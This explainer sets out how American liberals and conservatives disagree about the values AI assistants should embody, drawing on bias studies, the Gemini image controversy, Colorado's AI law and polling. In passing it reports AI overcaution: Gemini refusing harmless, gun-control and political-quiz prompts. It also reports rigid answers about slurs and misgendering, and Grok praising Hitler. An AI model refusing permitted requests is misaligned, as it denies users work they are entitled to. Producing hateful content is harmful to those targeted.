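# How political groups within one country disagree about the values AI systems should embody

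## Political groups, values and AI systems: the basic terms

Political disagreement over AI values is a dispute among people in one country about how AI systems should answer users with opposed politics. It mostly concerns AI assistants, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer questions in ordinary language. They run on a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), an experiment on six assistants, OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users. Those users disagree about abortion, race, gender, religion and offensive speech, and about which answers on these subjects count as biased. Most of the research comes from the United States, where "liberal" means the political left, whose main party is the Democrats, and "conservative"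 means the right, whose main party is the Republicans.

### One question, four answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of the answers. One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance, and that abolition "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime. Raters saw it as left-leaning.

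A conservative answer would instead be that some murders deserve death, that victims' families have a claim to justice, and that the threat of execution may stop other killers. Chatbots can write this on request. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to argue each side of 20 contested policies, including the death penalty, and to state the arguments as facts rather than attribute them to "supporters".

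They also had it write balanced answers of at most 150 words. Each answer begins by acknowledging more than one perspective, gives each side a paragraph of equal length, and ends with the trade-offs without choosing a side. In the study Harrison describes, a Google model prompted to be neutral produced a similar answer on the death penalty, with strong arguments for both sides and a note that there was "no widespread consensus".

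An AI system can also refuse to answer. RealClearWire's *AI’s Left-Wing Bias on Crime and Gun Control* (2024), a conservative opinion piece, complained that Google's Gemini answered none of its gun-control questions and replied that it was still "learning how to answer". More recently, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reported that Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. The line between a refusal and a balanced answer is not fixed. Timoneda counts a reply that discusses the subject without taking a position as a refusal, but another researcher might count the same reply as balanced.

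In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the OpenAI and DeepSeek models both produced arguments against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

### Facts, values and whom to trust

A person who objects to the Alibaba answer might think that it gets the facts wrong, that it reflects the wrong priorities, or that a company should not be giving it. People often don't separate these complaints in public debate.

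The factual part consists of questions that evidence could in principle settle, such as whether the death penalty deters crime and whether courts impose it equally on Black and White defendants. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) asked 3,554 adults about these questions separately from the moral one. The party groups in its results include independents who lean towards a party.

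| Share who agree, July 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favour the death penalty for murder | 84% | 51% | 33 |
| It is morally justified for a crime like murder | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Black and White people are equally likely to receive it for similar crimes | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| It deters serious crime | 55% | 25% | 30 |
| Safeguards ensure that no innocent person dies | 38% | 14% | 24 |

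Hall gives the death penalty as an example of a topic on which people might agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. He seems only partly right, because the widest gap in the table concerns a question of fact.

Still, the dispute also involves a value disagreement, meaning one that remains when both sides accept the same facts. In the same survey, 73% of adults say there is a risk that the state will execute an innocent person, and 66% favour the death penalty, so at least 39% accept the risk that opponents point to and favour the penalty anyway. Better evidence about wrongful convictions might move some of them, but it cannot establish how many wrongful deaths, if any, a just punishment is worth.

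Trust matters at two levels, one of which is trust in sources. In 2024 Gemini supported its view that the death penalty does not deter crime with a report from the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no conclusive evidence either way. A critic in the conservative magazine The New American replied that nearly all the Academy's reports are similarly inconclusive, including some on gun-control laws that the chatbots never mentioned. The dispute then becomes one about whose research counts and who chooses it. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are really about these questions.

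The other level is trust in whoever decides what the chatbot says. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that without better tools for measuring ideological bias, technology executives end up setting the ideological direction of their models. People who share the executives' politics can still object to this. For example, an opponent of the death penalty might agree with all of the Alibaba answer but not want a company to press it on millions of people.

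### Party, ideology and issue position

The groups in these disputes also need defining, because a term like "conservatives" can mean members of a party, people who share an ideology or people on one side of a single issue.

Party identification is a person's sense of belonging to a party. American surveys ask people whether they generally think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, and then ask independents which party they are closer to. *Political Partisanship as a Social Identity* (Huddy and Bankert, 2017) describes two accounts of what this measures. In the instrumental account, it is a running tally of how well a party performs and how close its policies are to the person's own views. In the expressive account, it is more like following a sports team. People join the party whose supporters seem to be like them, and strong fans stay through defeats. Evidence supports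 both accounts, and the balance between them may change between election season and quieter times. A party's measured size depends heavily on whether independents who lean toward it are counted. ABC News (2026), using Gallup data, put Republicans at 25% of Americans, or 40% with the independents who lean Republican.

Ideology, in the stricter sense, is a set of connected attitudes, so that someone's view on taxes helps predict their view on immigration. Political scientists call this connection "constraint", a term from Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which found it in only a small percentage of Americans. In a looser sense, ideology is the label people give themselves. The book *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* treats that label as varying in both kind (liberal or conservative) and degree (how strongly someone identifies with it). People's labels don't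 always match their attitudes. Huddy and Bankert cite an estimate that roughly 30% of American conservatives hold liberal positions on economic and social policy.

An issue position is the side a person takes on a single policy question, such as whether abortion should be legal.

A factory worker might oppose new restrictions on guns, approve of labor unions, and call herself a Republican because her family and church friends do. Her party identification is Republican, her position on guns is conservative, and her position on unions is liberal, but her ideology, in the strict sense, is hard to state. People like her are probably not rare. Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence* found that 52% of Republicans approve of unions, and an older poll in NCJA's *Most favor curbing gun violence over gun rights in new poll* found that two-thirds of Republicans put gun rights ahead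 of controlling gun violence. The polls come from different years, but if both figures held at once, nearly a fifth of Republicans or more would hold both views.

People's views on a single issue can look different depending on the question asked. Only 19% of Republicans in the Gallup poll want unions to have more influence, so Republicans who approve of unions may not want them to be stronger. *Gun Policy* (Newport, Neman and Fufunan, 2026) reviewed many national surveys and found that Americans favour both a constitutional right to own guns and stricter gun laws.

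Larger studies show the same looseness:

- Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, sorted 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values, leaving party out. Most Americans were neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative, and roughly 15% of each party's supporters landed in groups on the other side of center.
- Borelli (2026), in *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology*, reported that only about a quarter of each party's supporters place themselves exactly where they place their party on an 11-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.
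- Stray and colleagues asked each of 7,434 people for their positions on four of the 20 issues and computed the single line that best summarized the answers. It was recognizably a liberal–conservative line, but views on unions and the death penalty ran almost at right angles to it, so a person's place on the line says little about either.

The death penalty also divides Democrats. Pew Research Center found that 62% of liberal Democrats oppose it, while 62% of moderate and conservative Democrats favour it. An answer in favour of abolition would displease many Democrats, and the reason would be hard to explain from a study that groups readers only by party.

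### What goes into an assistant's answer

A company makes a chatbot by training a model and then giving it instructions. Nobody writes the answers out in advance, so the complaint that a company "programmed" a chatbot to hold some view is a little misleading.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next word or piece of a word. The result is a set of weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Timoneda's example, a model with only pretraining is likely to follow a question about the capital of France with another question, about the capital of Germany.

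Preference training turns this text-continuer into an assistant by teaching it to produce the answers that raters prefer. Developers usually do instruction tuning first, in which the model learns from questions paired with good answers; a few thousand pairs can be enough. Then the model writes several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine in the method Timoneda describes), and human raters rank them from best to worst. A second model learns from the rankings to predict how well a new answer would score, and the developers adjust the assistant's weights until its answers score highly. Many companies now use AI raters as well.

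Some AI companies publish written rules for how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution". These documents cover when the assistant should answer, decline or challenge a user. Timoneda points out that a company writing such rules has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. The rules are written in prose and take effect largely through training, in which raters apply them, along with their own judgment, to tens of thousands of prompts.

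A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator (whoever runs the product) gives the model before the user's message. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. The Washington Post's test used a system prompt that required each model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and never in the first person. Companies may also add filters that block a request or alter an answer before it reaches the user. A default answer is what the user receives when nobody has asked the model to take a side or to be balanced. Developers disclose only part of this process, and Timoneda notes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behavior.

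### Why a shared product makes the dispute public

A reader who finds a newspaper too liberal can buy a different one. In countries with a partisan press, conservatives and liberals have long read different papers, and neither group has much reason to care about the other's editorial pages.

People choose an AI assistant to draft letters or fix code, but they also get its answer on the death penalty. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty end up using the same product. Neither side can have its preferred default unless the other side gets it too, so a difference of taste that could have stayed private becomes a fight over one company's decision.

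What an AI assistant says is also harder to examine than what a newspaper prints. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same page, which a critic can show to others. An assistant, Timoneda observes, writes a separate answer for each user, usually in a private conversation, and can draw on what that user has already disclosed. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that AI companies play a more active part than social media platforms did, because their products generate political speech rather than arrange what other people wrote. She thinks even people who never discuss politics with a chatbot will encounter its text elsewhere. Fewer people use AI directly for political advice than the total number of users suggests. Schaul cites a March 2026 survey in which few Americans used AI to help them understand politics, though nearly half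 used it at least occasionally for news.

Some companies sell chatbots with a declared political leaning, much like partisan newspapers, but for now the label is a poor guide to a chatbot's answers. The right-wing social media site Gab offers a model, Arya, "built with Christian values and conservative principles". In the Washington Post's test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 50% of Arya's answers were exclusively left-leaning, compared with 43% for the mainstream Claude Opus 4.8.

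Better-made partisan chatbots might not be welcome. Hall told Harrison that a choice of models would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone, but he also worried that people would hear only what they already believe. Stray and colleagues accept some AI built for advocacy, but would prefer one source that everyone trusts to a separate trusted source for each hostile camp. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed combining a default version "as neutral as possible" with personalization, since "neutral" means different things to different people. OpenAI would still decide what "neutral" means for everyone who never changes the settings.

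## The values in dispute: accuracy, equality, harm, free speech and religion

Altman's default, "as neutral as possible", is hardest to specify when two values conflict and progressives and conservatives rank them differently. Five such conflicts account for much of the American argument about AI. "Conservative" and "progressive" refer here to ideologies, not parties.

### Accuracy against representation

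In February 2024 Google let Gemini generate images of people. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported anger at Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as often downplaying or ignoring white people. Google turned the feature off and published an explanation the next day.

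*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a post by the senior vice president responsible for Google's search business, attributes the errors to two faults. Google had tuned the generator to show people of several ethnicities when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog, because its users come from all over the world. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range of people is plainly wrong, such as a particular historical setting. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests. According to the post, a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have received an image that matched the request.

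Conservatives see a picture of Vikings as a claim about what Vikings looked like. In their view, if a company will distort that claim for a social goal, even a decent one, users can't tell what else it has distorted, and most answers are harder to check than a picture of Vikings. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024).

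Progressives tend to start from a different request, a picture of "a doctor," which has no single correct answer. A model trained on photographs from the web will draw whoever appears in them most often. They argue that if nearly every doctor comes out as a white man, the pictures are also inaccurate and give children a false idea of who can become a doctor.

These positions conflict less than the uproar suggested. Progressives had no reason to defend images of Black Nazi soldiers, and Google agreed that the historical pictures were wrong. The positions differ mainly on generic requests, such as one for a picture of a doctor, because "accurate" then depends on the reference population. That could be doctors in the United States today, doctors worldwide, or the doctors a country hopes to have. Researchers can measure the proportions for the first two, but choosing among the three is a value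 judgment.

Most of the anger over Gemini's images was about trust. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that some critics saw a company culture with a "pro-diversity bias", while others saw a good-faith attempt that failed. Raghavan's technical explanation is believable. But a critic could accept it and still wonder why nobody at Google tried a historical prompt before release, or whether anyone who did felt able to object.

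### Equal treatment against equal outcomes

AI systems also score people, for instance when they apply for jobs or loans. One idea of fairness is that the same rule should apply to everyone, whatever their race or sex. Another is that results matter too, and a large gap between groups is a reason to suspect the rule. American discrimination law contains a version of each. "Disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of their group. "Disparate impact" occurs when a policy hurts one group more, intentionally or not, and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job.

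Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a firm that can interview 80 of them. A model scores each applicant, and a score of 75 means the applicant has a 75% chance of doing the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants scoring 70 or more | 60 | 20 |
| Interviews with one cut-off at 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Interviews with equal rates | 40 | 40 |

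To equalize the rates, the firm has to turn away 20 people from group A who passed the cut-off and invite 20 from group B who didn't. If their average scores are 75 and 60 respectively, the firm gives up 15 people who would have done well and gains 12. A conservative would object less to the net loss of three good workers than to 20 people losing their interviews because of the group they belong to.

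A progressive would ask where the scores came from. If the model learned from supervisors who had marked group B 15 points too low, those 20 applicants really average 75, and the firm loses nothing by the exchange. The single cut-off would look impartial but pass on the supervisors' prejudice. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores that shut out Black workers and had no demonstrated connection to the job. Under disparate-impact law, an employer can defend an unequal result by showing that its test measures what the work requires.

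The Colorado General Assembly brought this argument into AI law with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" against people because of race, sex, religion or another protected trait. The law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services. It exempted systems whose only purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

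In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's. According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), the law might push companies to build models that give "false results" to prevent any "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The second phrase comes from the statute, but the order left out the word immediately before it, "unlawful". With that word included, the law looks much narrower, because it covered only differences that other law already prohibited.

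A developer who raises group B's scores from 60 to 75 to satisfy a regulator makes the output false if the 60s were accurate, but corrects it if they reflected supervisors' prejudice. The disagreement over "false results" is therefore partly factual, and the answer will differ from one system to another. Evidence can't settle what a firm owes to applicants whose scores are accurate but low because they went to worse schools.

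xAI sued Colorado in April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) then moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and yet exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. The exemption is the more awkward part for progressives, since it permits in one direction what the law forbids in general. They could answer that advertising a job more widely takes it from nobody. Tech Policy Press argued that the December order was less about AI than about the president's wider campaign against disparate-impact liability. That may well be so, but it doesn't answer the equal-protection argument.

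Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, after complaints from the federal government and industry, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), has no special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision. If the decision goes against them, they can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. They can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. The state published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October.

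In July 2026, two months after Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act, the FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement that still used the original act as its example of a law that appears to make companies alter outputs to serve "the state's ideological objectives".

### Preventing harm against free speech

In February 2023 Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, asked ChatGPT whether someone could say a racial slur if that were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. ChatGPT answered that saying the slur would never be morally acceptable. The exchange spread quickly because hardly anyone, whatever their politics, agrees with that answer.

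A sensible progressive position is much weaker than ChatGPT's. An assistant can write abuse faster than any person, in unlimited variety, and tailor it to a particular victim. This harms the people targeted, and some of them stop speaking in public, which is also a loss of free speech. A company that declines to write a slur hasn't silenced anyone, since the user can still type it. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts after the company had loosened its instructions, and progressives could reasonably point to this as an example of what happens when companies remove limits.

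Conservatives usually grant that AI systems should refuse some requests, but they worry that "harmful" and "hateful" can be defined too broadly. A rule first applied to slurs may later cover a blunt opinion about immigration or a Bible verse about sex. Novelists and historians need to quote offensive language, and a filter that checks only for particular words can't distinguish a quotation from an insult. When millions of people write with tools from a few companies, those companies' refusals begin to resemble a general rule about what people may say. Raghavan's admission that Gemini treated "very anodyne prompts as sensitive" suggests that conservatives aren't alone in seeing over-refusal as a problem.

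Any filter lets some abuse through and blocks some harmless requests, and tightening it reduces the first error but increases the second. Researchers can measure both rates, but how to weigh a novelist's blocked request against the harassment of a victim is a disagreement about values. Trust also matters, because somebody has to define the categories and each side expects the other to do it badly.

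Governments make the problem worse. Colorado's 2024 law didn't treat chatbots as high-risk if their usage policy banned "discriminatory or harmful" content and they played no substantial part in an important decision. The content condition seems to have had little legal force, because a chatbot that played no such part didn't meet the law's definition of high-risk anyway. Still, the law referred approvingly to a very vague speech rule. The 2026 replacement drops that condition in favor of a policy against using the chatbot's output in such decisions. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, accused state governments of trying to impose a "censorship agenda" on American AI.

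Federal policy has drawn the same accusation from the other side. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained that the FTC's proposal would treat a company as deceptive if it steered its outputs toward an undisclosed ideological agenda rather than what users ask for or reasonably expect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, replied that this would violate the First Amendment by making the Commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that a disclaimer requirement would make the problem worse.

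### Which words are neutral on gender identity

When a user asks whether transgender women should compete in women's sports, the assistant has to choose a term for these athletes before it makes any argument. Many conservatives think using "transgender women" concedes the point at issue, that the athletes are women, while many progressives think using "biological males" denies it and is insulting.

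A respectable institution supports each vocabulary. The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, advises reporters to avoid the term "biological male". In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "sex" to mean an unchangeable biological classification as male or female. An assistant trained on newspapers would use different words from one trained on current federal documents, even if neither developer had a political plan.

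Conservatives who favor the biological terms argue that sports, prisons and medicine separate people by body, so the words should describe the body. They also argue that nobody should have to affirm something they believe is false. Progressives reply that "woman" has always been a social category as well as a bodily one, and that people ordinarily get to say who they are. They add that using someone's chosen name and pronouns is a small burden on the speaker, while refusing can hurt the person a great deal.

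Evidence seems less able to settle the dispute over the word "woman" than the other disputes. It could narrow disagreement on some related questions, such as how much athletic advantage remains after hormone treatment. But two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the word, because they disagree about what the category is for.

Workarounds help only a little. "Athletes who were born male and identify as women" is longer and sounds like plain description, but progressive style guides prefer "assigned male at birth", and conservatives object that a doctor records a baby's sex and doesn't assign it. An assistant could repeat whichever term the user chose, but it would then word its answers differently for different users and repeat any loaded language in their questions. It could explain that the terms are disputed, which is honest but tedious in a 30-word answer,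 and it would still have to use one of them.

In the best-known case, reported by the BBC in February 2024, Gemini answered that it would never be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Jenner said she would be fine with being misgendered in that situation. Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" cites an answer of this kind. The answer is poor evidence of what progressives believe, since the person whose dignity was at stake rejected it. A likelier explanation is that training had rewarded firm answers about misgendering, and the model applied the rule to a situation its trainers had never considered. A conservative might reply that they object to the trainers' choice of which rules to make firm.

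### Secular against religious outlooks

Vice President JD Vance extended the complaint to religion in a speech on 1 December 2026 at Samford University, a Christian university in Alabama. According to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he said that the creators of nearly every major AI model hold secular and progressive views and build them directly into the model's answers. Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026) reported that he also presented the bias as a threat to free speech.

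"Secular" is the newer half of the charge, and a serious argument supports it. A devout Catholic might ask an AI system whether to leave an unhappy marriage. A typical answer might discuss safety, feelings, children and money, and suggest a counselor, without attacking religion. But she believes that marriage is a sacrament and that she made a vow before God, so she would see omitting both as taking a position on her question.

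Secularists reply that Americans belong to many religions and tens of millions belong to none. Most of them can use an answer without theological premises, and a user who wants Catholic advice can ask for it. A religious default would also have to follow a particular religion's teachings. Catholics and Baptists disagree about divorce, for example, and a government that pushed companies toward faith would soon have to choose which faith to promote.

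The factual part of Vance's claim is that developers hold these views, that the answers lean the same way, and that the developers' views cause the lean. The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall is evidence that people perceive a left-leaning slant in many answers. But it measured political slant, so it offers little evidence about whether the answers are secular. A slant alone also doesn't show that employees put it there on purpose.

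Parker Molloy replied four days later in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Vance accuses AI developers of spreading their politics through their models but seems to excuse "the one guy who's been caught doing it", Musk, whose company has changed Grok's instructions after the chatbot gave answers he disliked. This is a strong argument about trust, because someone who objects to hidden politics in AI should object most where the evidence of interference is best, and an exception for a political ally suggests that the objection is to the other side's politics. It is a weaker argument about the models themselves, because Vance could be inconsistent about Grok and still be right about the other models.

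Making AI's answers more religious might not satisfy Vance. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the use of AI for marital advice "kind of satanic" in a podcast interview three months earlier. Someone who thinks a machine shouldn't counsel the Catholic wife at all would still object if it quoted the catechism.

### Why liberals and conservatives weigh these values differently

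The best-known psychological explanation is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed in the 2000s. It divides moral concern into five foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Researchers measure these by asking people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One purity statement is that people should not do revolting things even when nobody gets hurt.

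Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published the main early study in 2009. It had 2,212 volunteers, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative, according to *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025). Liberals relied mostly on harm and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five moral foundations.

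This fits the religious conflict well. A liberal who is told that an AI's answer about divorce ignores the marriage vow is likely to ask who gets hurt. A conservative may think that the vow and the authority of the church matter even if nobody gets hurt. Disputes over gender identity are similar, at least for people who see the difference between the sexes as part of a moral order.

The original moral foundations theory fits the fairness conflict badly. Its sample item for fairness is about a friend who wants to cut into a long line, which both camps disapprove of. Colorado's dispute is between two kinds of fairness that the original questionnaire lumped together. Haidt, Graham and others later split the foundation into equality and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit, and that fits the hiring example better. The slur case is also odd, because a rule against saying a word even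 to save millions of lives looks more like a purity rule than a harm rule. Purity is supposedly a conservative concern, but conservatives call this chatbot progressive.

The early sample consisted of volunteers, with more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so it did not represent the country. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm, and that liberals and conservatives differ in whom they see as vulnerable. On that view, the religious conservative thinks divorce hurts someone, perhaps the children or the couple's souls. In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith used surveys that followed the same people over several years and found that political ideology predicted later moral foundations. If they are right, the foundations may partly be reasons people adopt after choosing a side, and the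 theory describes the two camps better than it explains why they differ.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to language models, whose ordinary answers showed no consistent lean towards liberals or conservatives. When the researchers told a model to answer as a liberal, its answers moved closer to those of real liberals. When told to answer as a conservative, it matched real conservatives less well than before, and its answers stayed surprisingly close to its ordinary ones. This doesn't refute Vance, because agreeing or disagreeing with abstract statements is very different from writing about abortion. But it does suggest that conservatives could make a different complaint, that models represent them poorly even when asked to.

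### Divisions within each camp

The main division on the right is between religious conservatives, who see AI as a possible rival to the family and the church, and technology libertarians, who want the government out of the industry's way. A regulator would have to choose between the two, but Vance, as a politician, can appeal to both sides. In the September interview he spoke of a "really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies and mentioned a burial ceremony that people had held for a retired model. He has also called for AI innovation without "excessive regulation", which is the administration's position, and Molloy quotes him at Samford as wanting "the people building these technologies to succeed".

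Business conservatives raise different objections. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to Colorado's rules for its replacement law. These concern costs, vague terms and deadlines rather than woke ideology, so they could also apply to a law with no progressive content. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes the final version.

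On the left, Colorado's Democrats split over their own AI law. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in 2025 partly to reconsider it. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored both the original and its replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the first one "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time. Privacy and consumer advocates were more concerned about the replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) listed what it removed, including the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that companies assess their systems' impact. Gender identity also divides the left, since some feminists reject the vocabulary that most progressive organizations use.

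Free speech produces the least predictable alliances. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI argues in its suit, among other claims, that Colorado's law violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and discriminating by viewpoint. EFF makes a similar argument against the FTC. If a state may not tell xAI what its model should output, it is hard to see why the FTC may tell Google. When the Justice Department joined xAI's side, it emphasized an equal-protection claim, which doesn't raise that difficulty.

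## How far the public is divided: survey evidence

Most of the people making these arguments are politicians, lawyers, executives and campaigners, and the public may be less divided than they are. Since early 2025 pollsters have asked tens of thousands of Americans about AI. They have mostly asked how people feel about it, such as whether it worries them, or how the country should govern it. They have rarely asked how an AI system should behave when a user brings up abortion or the death penalty.

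If people share feelings about AI or views on what government should do about it, that is weak evidence that they agree on how AI systems should behave. A Republican may worry about AI because she thinks chatbots are woke, and a Democrat because he thinks they repeat racist stereotypes. Both would tell a pollster that they are worried, but they would ask a developer for opposite changes.

### Feelings towards AI

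Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported on a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party. The Republican figure had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%.

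Later polls suggest that Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 and published the results in October. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that majorities of both parties held that view, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

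Pew's question and AP-NORC's measure different things, so the two gaps don't show a trend. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico who fears that AI will make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but says "the speed doesn't really bother me". She might well count as concerned in Pew's survey but not in AP-NORC's.

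Opinion also moves quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 39% unfavorably in early October 2026, compared with 46% and 45% of all Americans. Republicans had split 47% to 48% a month earlier and 55% to 38% in December 2025, so their views seem to have worsened and then recovered within a year. Some of this may be noise. *Views of AI and data centers*, which covers another Navigator poll, gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the full sample and a higher one for subgroups.

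Navigator found that 33% of Americans approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Navigator is a progressive group that advises on political messages, so it has an interest in finding issues on which he is weak. But AP-NORC, which has no such interest, found a similar figure of 31%.

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question, as two surveys about jobs show. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, paid for the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic 2026), a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over conducted in November and December 2025. In it, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried that AI would cause job losses. A few months later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens and asked those with jobs about their own work. Half of the employed Democrats worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with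 32% of the employed Republicans.

Part of the difference is that people can expect layoffs without expecting to be laid off. The scoring may also contribute. Anthropic let people rate their worry on a five-point scale and counted everyone above the bottom point as worried, so a mildly uneasy Republican and a frightened Democrat look the same. Anthropic notes that disagreements were mostly about intensity.

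### How the country should govern AI

Supporters of both parties want the government to act on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on either goal. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

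Anthropic's much larger survey had similar results. In it, 79% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 69% of independents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and the parties were only three points apart on national security. Anthropic concluded that Americans' views on most questions about AI did not differ much by party, region or education.

Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion that both parties' voters want regulation, because it helps the company's own policy proposals. Anthropic published the results alongside a reminder of those proposals, which include mandatory safety testing by independent bodies and government power to block dangerous systems. But it also reported that only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

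That distrust may have some basis. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared a representative sample of 743 Americans with 175 people who worked on AI. The AI workers rated values such as fairness and privacy as less important overall than the public sample did, and emphasized different ones.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, got a similar result to Anthropic's on regulation. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people and found strong support for regulating AI among both Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters. About 80% of respondents nationwide wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. The institute campaigns against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, so it too had an interest in this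 result. The AP-NORC poll is therefore better evidence of bipartisan concern, though its questions were about priorities rather than particular laws.

The parties disagree more about who should regulate AI. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

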